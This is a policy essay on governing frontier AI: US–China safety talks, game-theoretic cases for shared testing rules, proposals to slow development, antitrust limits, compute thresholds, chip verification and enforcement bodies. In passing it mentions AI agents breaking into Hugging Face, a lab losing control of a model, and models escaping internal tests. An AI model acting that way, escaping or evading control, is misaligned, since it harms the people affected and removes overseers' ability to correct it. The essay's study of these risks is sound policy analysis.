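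However, China had cancelled those maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They didn't resume until April 2024. Beijing may therefore keep a safety channel open during one dispute and close it over another that it considers more serious. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment, would probably be "a pretty big red line".

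The AI dialogue is particularly exposed to trade disputes because Bessent and He also negotiate on trade. On 6 November China used a call between them to protest against recent American restrictions. The US trade representative, who joined the call, wanted China to keep its promises on farm goods and rare earths. Bessent's department then helped to direct the chip rule. Either government could easily delay work on the incident channel to get a concession on chips or soybeans. But these officials meet often, while the diplomats who ran the Geneva talks met once.

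Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thought talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. That problem comes from divisions in the Trump administration as much as from the controls. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), said Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has less reason to like that arrangement, since China would be helping to make AI safer while remaining behind.

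How much trust the channel needs depends on the incident. If an American AI agent shut down a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital would notice, and Washington would want to explain quickly however bad the chip dispute was. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in 1967 while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. But if a Chinese laboratory briefly lost control of a model and nobody outside noticed, Beijing would gain little by reporting it and might give Washington an argument for tighter export controls. The chip dispute probably discourages reports like this the most, even though they could help developers in the other country avoid the same failure.

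## Arguments for and against common safety rules

Like a government that reports its own laboratory's failure, a company that holds a model back for more tests bears a cost for other people's benefit. It protects people who will never be its customers, while its rivals use the time to catch up. The main argument for common safety rules generalises from such cases:

1. A failure of a frontier model can harm people far from the company or country that built it.
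2. Testing and delay cost the developer that chooses them, in money and in its position against rivals.
3. Each developer, and each government, therefore pays for its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.
4. So each takes less care than all of them would prefer.
5. A rule that binds everyone at once lets each of them take care without falling behind.

If all five are true, common rules can leave even the developers they restrict better off.

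The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare service support the first premise. Evidence for the second comes from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed in July 2026, asking the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

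The third premise is only partly true, because a developer also suffers from its own accidents. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) and work on its next model, Astra. But OpenAI resumed work in time to release GPT-6 Astra in September.

### A game with two developers

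Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or rush it out. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by testing. A does better by rushing either way, and B is in the same position, so both rush and get 1, though each would get 3 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, since A does better by rushing even if it is certain that B will test.

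The table leaves out any damage that a rushed model does to both developers, for example through an accident that turns the public against AI. Take 2 from both whenever anyone rushes:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B tests, A now does best by testing too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. A still does better to rush if B rushes, because the damage happens anyway and testing would also leave A behind. A's choice therefore depends on how far it trusts B to test. If A thinks B will test with probability q, testing brings A an average of 3q − 2(1 − q) and rushing brings 2q − (1 − q), so testing is better when q is above one half.

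The more damage a rushed model would do, the less A needs to trust B. If the damage to each developer were 10 instead of 2, A would test if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that B would too. A frightening incident can therefore make cooperation easier without making anyone more trusting, because it raises everybody's estimate of the damage.

In the first game, an agreement needs a penalty to hold. Suppose both developers promise to test, and one that breaks the promise has a probability p of being caught and given a penalty of F. Rushing while the other tests is then worth 4 − pF on average, against 3 for testing, so the agreement holds if pF exceeds 1. The penalty must be above 10 if inspectors catch one cheat in ten, or above 2 if they catch half.

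The 1 in that condition stands for what a developer gains by rushing, and real fines can be compared with real gains in the same way. Suppose skipping a test is worth €50 million to a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for that company is €600 million, so a one-in-twelve chance of paying it would cancel the gain. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would cancel only a small part of the gain, even if the company were certain to pay it.

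Real developers also compete repeatedly, so the fear that a rival will rush next time can partly replace a fine in deterring them from rushing now. That fear is weaker if they expect the first company to automate AI research to gain a permanent lead, since there may be no next time.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was his worry that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

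He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two would be useful.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access its own employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take on its own.

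In the terms of the game, resident evaluators raise p, the chance of catching a breach, but do not change F. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but held back some of what they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

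The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei the same day. Sam Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This roughly matches the prediction from the first game, that everyone endorses restraint but waits for the others before making sacrifices. Keeping new capabilities from the public, as Musk suggested, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the models responsible were running in an internal test.

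Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump's remark implies a larger payoff for rushing alone. If that payoff is 10 instead of 4, the shared damage has to exceed 7 before testing is the best response to a rival that tests. Trump and Amodei disagree largely about whether the prize or the damage is greater, and neither can be measured in advance.

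### Six weeks of delay

By 30 November Anthropic had gone further and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks substantial when a few months often separate the leading American companies. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

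The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect less from the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate they think is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Both judgements can be right, because six weeks is long compared with the gaps between rivals but gives little time to solve the problem.

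Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives the project's median estimates, which are very uncertain. The estimates assume that the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid progress. For the 60-to-90-day wait, they also assume that it applies to every improvement in the models.

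| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The rule Amodei wants for everybody would achieve several times as much as the one his company adopted alone, as one would expect if competition limits how cautious a single company can be.

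Some evidence suggests otherwise. According to the blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of its lead. No company in the first game would do that. Amodei explains it as a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. If a developer that tests gained a reputation worth more than 1 to it, that would work as well as a penalty. But Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so the companies they turn down may misjudge how much those practices matter in recruiting.

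*Same Song, New Ticker* also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. That matters little for a voluntary gesture, but if rivals had to match the delay, they would want proof that it had happened.

### The antitrust obstacle

Developers might try to escape the dilemma by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but American law makes this risky. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the 12 September exchange among the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions worth less. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own but object to "collective restraint". In November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever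 Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn some kinds outright, including a bare agreement between competitors to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI could fall into that group, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids endangered the public. A promise to pay for joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be much safer legally, but it would not slow the race between the companies.

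The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives can praise an idea in public on the same day without promising one another anything, and Musk's remark that research would probably not slow suggests that these four made no such promise.

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was sceptical, saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was enough, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*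 (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance on what companies may discuss.

The two federal antitrust agencies set a precedent for guidance in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance could cover jailbreaks and incident reports, but probably not release dates or the pace of research, which an agreement to slow down would need to cover. Guidance also would not stop customers from suing.

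A law mostly avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute haven't made an agreement with each other. This is a reason to prefer public rules to private pacts. One of the Chamber's experts drew that conclusion, opposing an antitrust exemption and asking for regulation in advance.

### Objections to common rules

Legislators may write a poor standard into law before anyone knows what a good one looks like. An article on the legal site Lawfare says many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not fit later models. Even people who want strong rules disagree about what to regulate. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, while the AI Futures Project would cap the computing power companies use for AI research, partly because it thinks nobody can yet reliably assess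 a model's risks. If countries signed a treaty based on the wrong approach, amending it could take years.

Supporters can reply that many duties, such as reporting break-ins, protecting model weights and admitting evaluators, don't depend on which test is best. An agency can set detailed thresholds in technical rules and revise them each year. The objection is a good reason to keep test scores out of a treaty, but a weak argument against having any rules. Fist and Khan make a related case for starting now to prepare the means to slow development, through steps that would have little downside if the risks proved exaggerated.

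Ferguson's point about moats is harder to answer because the companies that asked for a slowdown include the leaders, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would preserve their lead. Smaller companies would also have to pay for lawyers and evaluators out of much lower revenue. Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns cannot be aligned with his financial interests, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

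The revenue and compute thresholds in California and New York partly answer this objection, since they exempt start-ups with small models. They don't help a well-funded challenger that is about to catch the leaders, and a cap on research computing could hurt that company most. Amodei's demands are mixed evidence about his motives. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and developers to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, and a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Whatever his motives, the remedy is for somebody other than the leading companies to write the limits.

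Another worry is that the rules would constrain only developers who follow them honestly. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The company may have run tests without disclosing them, but outsiders could not tell. Domestic developers could easily fake their paperwork too. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game. Careless developers would then gain an advantage over careful ones, who would bear the burden of complying.

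In the game, this objection means that p times F is below 1. It is correct about any rule that relies on companies' own reports and small fines. Whether it is correct about a treaty depends on how well inspectors could detect a breach. But rules that only some developers obey can still reduce the danger for as long as those developers have the strongest models, because new dangerous abilities usually appear in those models first.

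The last objection to common safety rules is that Chinese developers won't follow them. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, China may take the lead in AI, and a government that cares little about safety might then set the rules for everyone. Amodei takes this risk seriously enough to call a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed reply. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another and keeps up with less effort. They train on the output of American models, buy training data a few months later at lower prices and copy methods that others have shown to work. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress estimates that this should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese models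 have trailed by only about seven months on average, and the institute attributes most of the difference between the two figures to training on American output.

If American companies held back their models for another six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy during that time, and the American lead might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without losing its lead. A cap on computing power would be riskier than delaying releases because it would reduce that lead. Evidence on how much Chinese developers gain from copying is also limited.

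This reply works only if the slowdown lasts months rather than years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is far longer than any American lead and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

### Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

People who share the same fears about AI disagree about whether the United States should keep its chip controls while it seeks an agreement on common safety rules.

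Amodei's November essay supports talks with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In January he had written that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry in the years when the most powerful systems were likely to arrive, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also backs three of the chip bills in Congress: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. On this view, a shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers behind, so American developers have time to test their systems, and it gives Washington something to offer in return for safety commitments. Supporters of this view predict that the American lead will hold or grow while the controls last, and that Beijing will become readier to negotiate as the shortage hurts.

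The AI Futures Project puts the steps in a different order. It would pause American AI research first, to show China that the offer was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would look for ways to slow China down only if the negotiations failed.

On the other side, Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that neither the United States nor China could win an AI arms race and that they should cooperate. Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in selling chips, said that the controls were spurring on Chinese chipmakers. American officials can learn much about where Nvidia's chips are from its sales records and export filings, but they have no such records for chips that Huawei designs and has made in China. If Huang was right, each tightening of the controls hastens a shift to chips that outsiders can't track, which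 makes an agreement limiting computing power harder to check. This side also predicts that Beijing will treat safety proposals from Washington as another way to hold China back, as Global Times did in September.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two camps. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

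The second game shows why a country that is behind might refuse an agreement even if it trusted its rival. In this game, an agreement would leave China permanently in second place, so mutual testing is worth only 1.5 to Beijing instead of 3. Rushing alone is worth 2, so Beijing would rush even if it were certain the Americans would test. Tighter chip controls might help by lowering the value of rushing, but they also lower the value of an agreement unless the agreement relaxes them. Washington would have to offer chips, or something else Beijing values as much, to raise the value of mutual testing above 2.

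So far the American government has not tried this. It has used chips to bargain over revenue and rare-earth magnets, but its published conditions for selling them to China include no safety tests or incident reports. The claim that the controls provide bargaining power over safety is therefore untested. The claim that they gain time has a similar weakness. The controls may have slowed China, though by how much is still disputed, but no law requires American developers to use the extra months for safety, and they have spent most of them competing with each other.

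The evidence that export controls and cooperation can coexist is no better. The Shenzhen meeting and the plans for AI talks survived the November rule on rented computing, so one more restriction does not always end cooperation. But neither government has yet had to give up anything for the talks.

Timing may partly reconcile the two positions. Chinese factories supply only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, so Beijing still has reason to want American chips, and much of the computing power China uses still comes from companies whose records Washington can see. Both of Washington's advantages will shrink as Huawei's output grows, whether or not the controls caused that growth. If Washington wanted to exchange chips for safety commitments, it would get more for them now than in five years.

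## What a binding agreement would need

If the United States offered China chips in return for safety commitments, the two governments would have to agree on which models the commitments covered, how each could check the other's compliance, who would do the checking and what would happen after a breach. The declarations signed since 2023 do not specify any of this.

### What triggers a duty

Most laws and treaty proposals start from training compute. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations, and those in California and New York at 10^26. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four would ban training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest proposal would also require monitoring of every cluster of more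 than 16 H100s.

An inspector can compare a developer's estimate of its training compute with the number of chips the developer has. But a compute threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years and about 10^24 in four. States would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time it would cover more universities and small companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research which found that a limit low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt a lot of harmless work.

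Developers can also improve a model after the training that the threshold measures. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, keeps it private and uses its output to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A developer can also let a finished model use more computing on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. The cost of running models is falling too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024.

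A capability threshold avoids these problems because the duty depends on what the model can do, such as break into a company network without help. However, testers can only apply it once the model exists, and by then someone could have stolen the model or it could have broken out of an internal test. The threshold also requires a common test, which the national institutes don't yet have. A developer that wants a low score can also put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities.

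The two kinds of threshold work better together. Tech Policy Press describes a proposal that Amodei published in the summer of 2026, under which outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed. A dangerous model could still fall below the compute threshold, so the authority would also need the power to designate smaller models, as the European Commission can.

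*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds for how much AI research is automated. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The thresholds would cover models that a company never sells, but they would depend on companies reporting honestly how much of their research AI does.

### Ways of checking

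Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that declared chips are used as promised. No method does all three. The readiness ratings in the table mostly follow Ansari.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Older chips, and chips from makers that don't take part | Near-term | Each owner's total computing power |
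| Location check | That a running chip is roughly where it should be | Chips in transit or switched off; what a chip computes | Near-term | Where data centres are |
| Inspection | That declared chips are present and working | Undeclared sites | Usable now | Equipment, layout and perhaps customers |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites; what a site computes | Usable now for large sites | Little from satellites; customers' electricity use from power companies |
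| Workload records | Whether a training run was as described | Runs on undeclared chips | Billing records now; strong proofs need research | Possibly training methods and weights |
| Features built into chips | How much a chip has computed; some designs could stop it | Chips without the feature | Needs years of research | Depends on the design |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false reports | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Usable now | Whatever the informant reveals |

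#### Declared chips

A chip register would list the serial number and owner of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips because few factories make them. Some governments are already moving towards this. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

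A register also makes spot checks possible. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The burden would be modest because owners already replace faulty chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year because of faults. At that rate, an owner of 20,000 chips might replace about 90 a year.

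Suppose that owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips. The chance that 20 random requests all miss the sold ones is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the inspectors would catch the owner 88% of the time. A penalty only slightly larger than the gain would then deter the sale, because p times F would exceed 1. The check would not detect an owner that keeps its chips and misuses them. Inspectors would also have to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

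Location checks are cheaper to repeat. A server at a known site sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for its Blackwell chips. An owner can make the result less precise by delaying replies, and someone who gains control of the server can fake it completely.

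Congress may soon require such checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill.

Inspectors can confirm more than a signal can, but people can fool them too. According to a 2026 US indictment, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent equipment to China and put dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in its place. One of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs. Video tours cost less than visits, but a company could use AI to fake the footage, so the auditor has to make requests that staff can't prepare for, such as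 opening a particular rack.

Visits to declared sites also don't show whether undeclared ones exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on such visits in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began combining inspections with other information about each country.

#### Hidden sites, and how many chips a run needs

At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 would perform about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, or about 1 kilowatt each, so the number of chips can be used to estimate the power the run needs.

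| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (threshold in California and New York) | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 2.6 × 10^24 operations | 750 (US limit on remote access) | 0.75 MW |
| 10^24 operations (strictest proposed ban) | 290 | 0.3 MW |

The largest of these runs would be hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that size. In one study, software detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample from satellite images, and a site for the 10^26 run would need nearly three times that much power.

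At the EU threshold, satellites are much less useful. The same software missed every sampled site below 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would need roughly 5,900 H100s for 100 days and draw about 6 megawatts. Satellites might therefore have missed the sites behind some of the best open-weight models. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

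Electricity records help to narrow the search for data centres, which draw power at a steady rate day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, including 137 in the United States. A government can also refuse to hand over its power companies' records, though it can't easily stop a satellite from observing its territory.

The 750 H100 chips allowed under the US limit would reach only about a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in 100 days. Satellites would not pick out such a cluster, but the US rule doesn't need them to, because data centre operators know who their customers are. However, the limit applies to computing speed, not total operations, so a Chinese company could reach the EU threshold by keeping 750 H100s busy for about 13 months.

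A developer could also split a run of 10^26 operations among 39 sites with 750 chips each. Ordinary internet links are far slower than those inside a data centre, but Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. An agreement would therefore have to add up a run's operations across sites and over time. Newer chips also make a run easier to hide, because about 13,000 of Nvidia's B200s could do the work of the 29,000 H100s.

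The most worrying figure is the number of chips already missing from public records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think closer research could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, they could handle 34 runs of 10^26 operations at once. They are unlikely to be in one place or under one owner, but a register that began with next year's chips would miss them all. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately concealed site with as many as 100,000 H100s.

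#### What the chips compute

Finding a data centre doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Cloud companies already keep records of chip hours, power and network traffic for billing. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to disguise it.

A stronger method would let inspectors rerun part of the training. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights during training and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Later the inspectors choose a stretch of training, repeat it and check that the resulting weights match the next fingerprint. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the model, but the rerun uses the real weights and data, so both sides have to trust the computer that performs it. *Fingerprinting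 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing a way to record all traffic in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust.

Secrecy matters more in verification than in any other part of an agreement. Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either.

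Future chips could do some of this work. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them. Researchers have proposed sealed counters, and chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began now, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also expects the small group of countries that dominates chipmaking to lose that dominance between 2032 and 2036, after which nobody could make every manufacturer include these features.

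A chip that an outsider can switch off also raises a political problem. After the June order on Anthropic's models, few governments would want their data centres to depend on a licence from Washington. One proposal would require several governments' approval, but nobody has worked out the details.

#### People who know

Some violations need very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found developers had made about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. An agreement that limited only large training runs would allow this research to continue, which would keep lowering the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. Scher proposes restricting the research as well, which would mean monitoring people.

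Scher lists 28 ways to do this, including resident auditors, interviews and software that checks a company's code for forbidden work. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is a manageable number. But many of the methods would be very intrusive, and they would matter less once AI systems did most of the research.

Rewards for whistleblowers are the easiest to introduce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same share of the fines for chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it. Someone who exposed a secret government project would need more than money, and Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers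 and their families.

### Who does the checking

Leaders who want a new institution usually mention the IAEA, which keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to confirm them. Inspectors can count chips too, but chips don't give off radiation that border guards could detect, and model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. The IAEA also works only with the consent of states and can't punish them. It can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

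In civil aviation, national regulators certify aircraft, while the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and reviews how well each country's regulator does its job, so no foreign inspector has to enter a company. Robert Trager of Oxford University proposed a similar body for AI in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. It would set standards for its members to write into their own laws, and would then certify countries, not companies. For example, it might require every member to make developers accept outside evaluation.

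Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks wary of doing business there. A former FATF official argues in Fortune (2026) that this changed behaviour without countries having to spend decades ratifying a treaty. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI version within months.

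Speed is an advantage, but this design is weakest on the issues that cause the most mistrust. Anyone can check whether a country's laws require developers to report incidents, but it is much harder to tell whether the government enforces those laws against a laboratory it considers vital to national security. Although the body would get some data from companies that supply computing power, it would have no inspectors to look for a hidden cluster.

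The FATF's lists also hurt countries mainly because international banks need access to dollars. In AI, the United States has the most comparable power, through its chips and models. A blacklist would probably work well against a small country that sheltered a careless developer, but badly against the United States.

States could also recognize each other's tests instead of creating a new body. This would save money, and governments on good terms could start soon. But every laboratory would need to be competent and have access to the models, and AISI lost early access in September because the White House asked developers to withhold it. Developers with something to hide would also have reason to choose a careless laboratory, since one approval would open every market.

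These designs could cover different parts of the same agreement. Recognition suits ordinary models, and a certifying body suits national laws. Inspectors are expensive and intrusive, so it makes sense to use them only for the largest clusters, which are also the easiest to find. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body funded by the AI industry and modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It could hire experts at industry salaries, but it would have to be strict with the companies that fund it.

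### What follows a breach

Proposals for AI agreements cover how to detect a breach in far more detail than how to respond to one. A workable agreement would probably respond first with questions and a deadline, then with an inspection, and with penalties only if the breach continued. The strongest penalties available are the loss of chips and customers.

#### Cutting off chips

Trager's certifying body would ask its members to trade AI technology only with countries that met its standards. The Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines to a country that fell short of them, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials. Together, these four countries could stop almost any country from expanding its computing power.

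Governments already use the supply chain as leverage, but for purposes other than AI safety. Since December 2025 the United States has led Pax Silica, a coalition that covers chips, computing power and critical minerals. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes membership as conditional on political alignment. The coalition could also reward good safety practice if the US government wanted it to.

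A threat to withhold chips works only against a country that would otherwise get them. China already can't buy Nvidia's best chips, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling it the H200 as well. Someone would have to start supplying China before a cutoff could punish it. The penalty is also slow, because the chips a country already has keep working for years. And it can't be used against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

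#### Closing markets

American companies need foreign customers. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers require independent audits and testing before release for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. These countries would also share laboratories and incident reports, and agree on red lines in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

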